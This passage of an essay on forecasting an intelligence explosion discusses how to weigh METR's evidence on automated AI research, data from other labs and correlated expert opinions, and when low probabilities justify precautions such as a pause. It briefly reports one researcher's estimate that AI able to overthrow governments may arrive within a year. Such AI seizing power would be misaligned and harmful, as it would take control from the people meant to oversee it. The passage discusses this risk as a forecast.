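He also argues that the report supports a claim about the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that this may come soon, but doubt that it would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because data outside AI research are hard to collect. In his view, the report therefore gives them no reason to change their minds about the later step. This is a good argument for updating each forecast separately, and it applies to anyone who changed their forecast of superintelligence as much as their forecast of automated research. But it overlooks Davidson's argument that the report is also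 moderate evidence that the feedback is strong.

Forecasters should also use evidence from other companies. Google's newest models have nearly closed the public gap with Anthropic's, even though Google's figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli thinks this suggests that AI's help isn't yet decisive. In the same month, Naam told forecasters to update on the data from OpenAI and Google, which he thinks show that AI will handle long research tasks much later than the AI Futures Project expects. A forecaster who revises her estimate as soon as METR publishes should be equally willing to revise it in response to evidence like this.

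Several well-known people became more alarmed that month, but a forecaster shouldn't count each of them as separate evidence. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, now sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Ajeya Cotra, whose calculations from METR's findings many others cite, is married to Christiano. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) mentions the marriage to show how small the community is, and reports that most people in it still think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. If five people in such a group change their minds after reading the same report, their opinions are all responses to the same evidence.

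### High stakes and probabilities

A small probability can justify a large precaution. Suppose preparing for an intelligence explosion costs 1 unit, and being unprepared for one would cost an extra 50 units. Preparation is worthwhile if the probability of an explosion is above 2%, so a forecaster at 12% and one at 60% should both prepare, without first settling their disagreement. Similarly, in their conversation with Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about the probability but agreed that society needs a plan that makes sense.

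More expensive measures are justified only at higher probabilities. If a pause in AI development would cost 10 units and prevent the same loss of 50, it is worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is above 20%. The forecaster who averaged 2% and 60% would support the pause if she used the plain mean and oppose it if she used the geometric mean. In cases like this, it is worth getting better evidence before choosing.

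High stakes don't make an intelligence explosion more likely. Someone who raises 12% to 40% because the consequences would be terrible, and then multiplies the probability by those consequences, counts them twice. Someone who lowers it to 1% because a pause would be expensive makes the same error in the other direction. Inflated warnings also lose their effect. If a town evacuates whenever the risk of a flood reaches 5%, it will evacuate about twenty times for every flood. Residents who were told 5% each time have no reason to stop trusting the forecaster, but if they had been told 50%, they would soon stop leaving.
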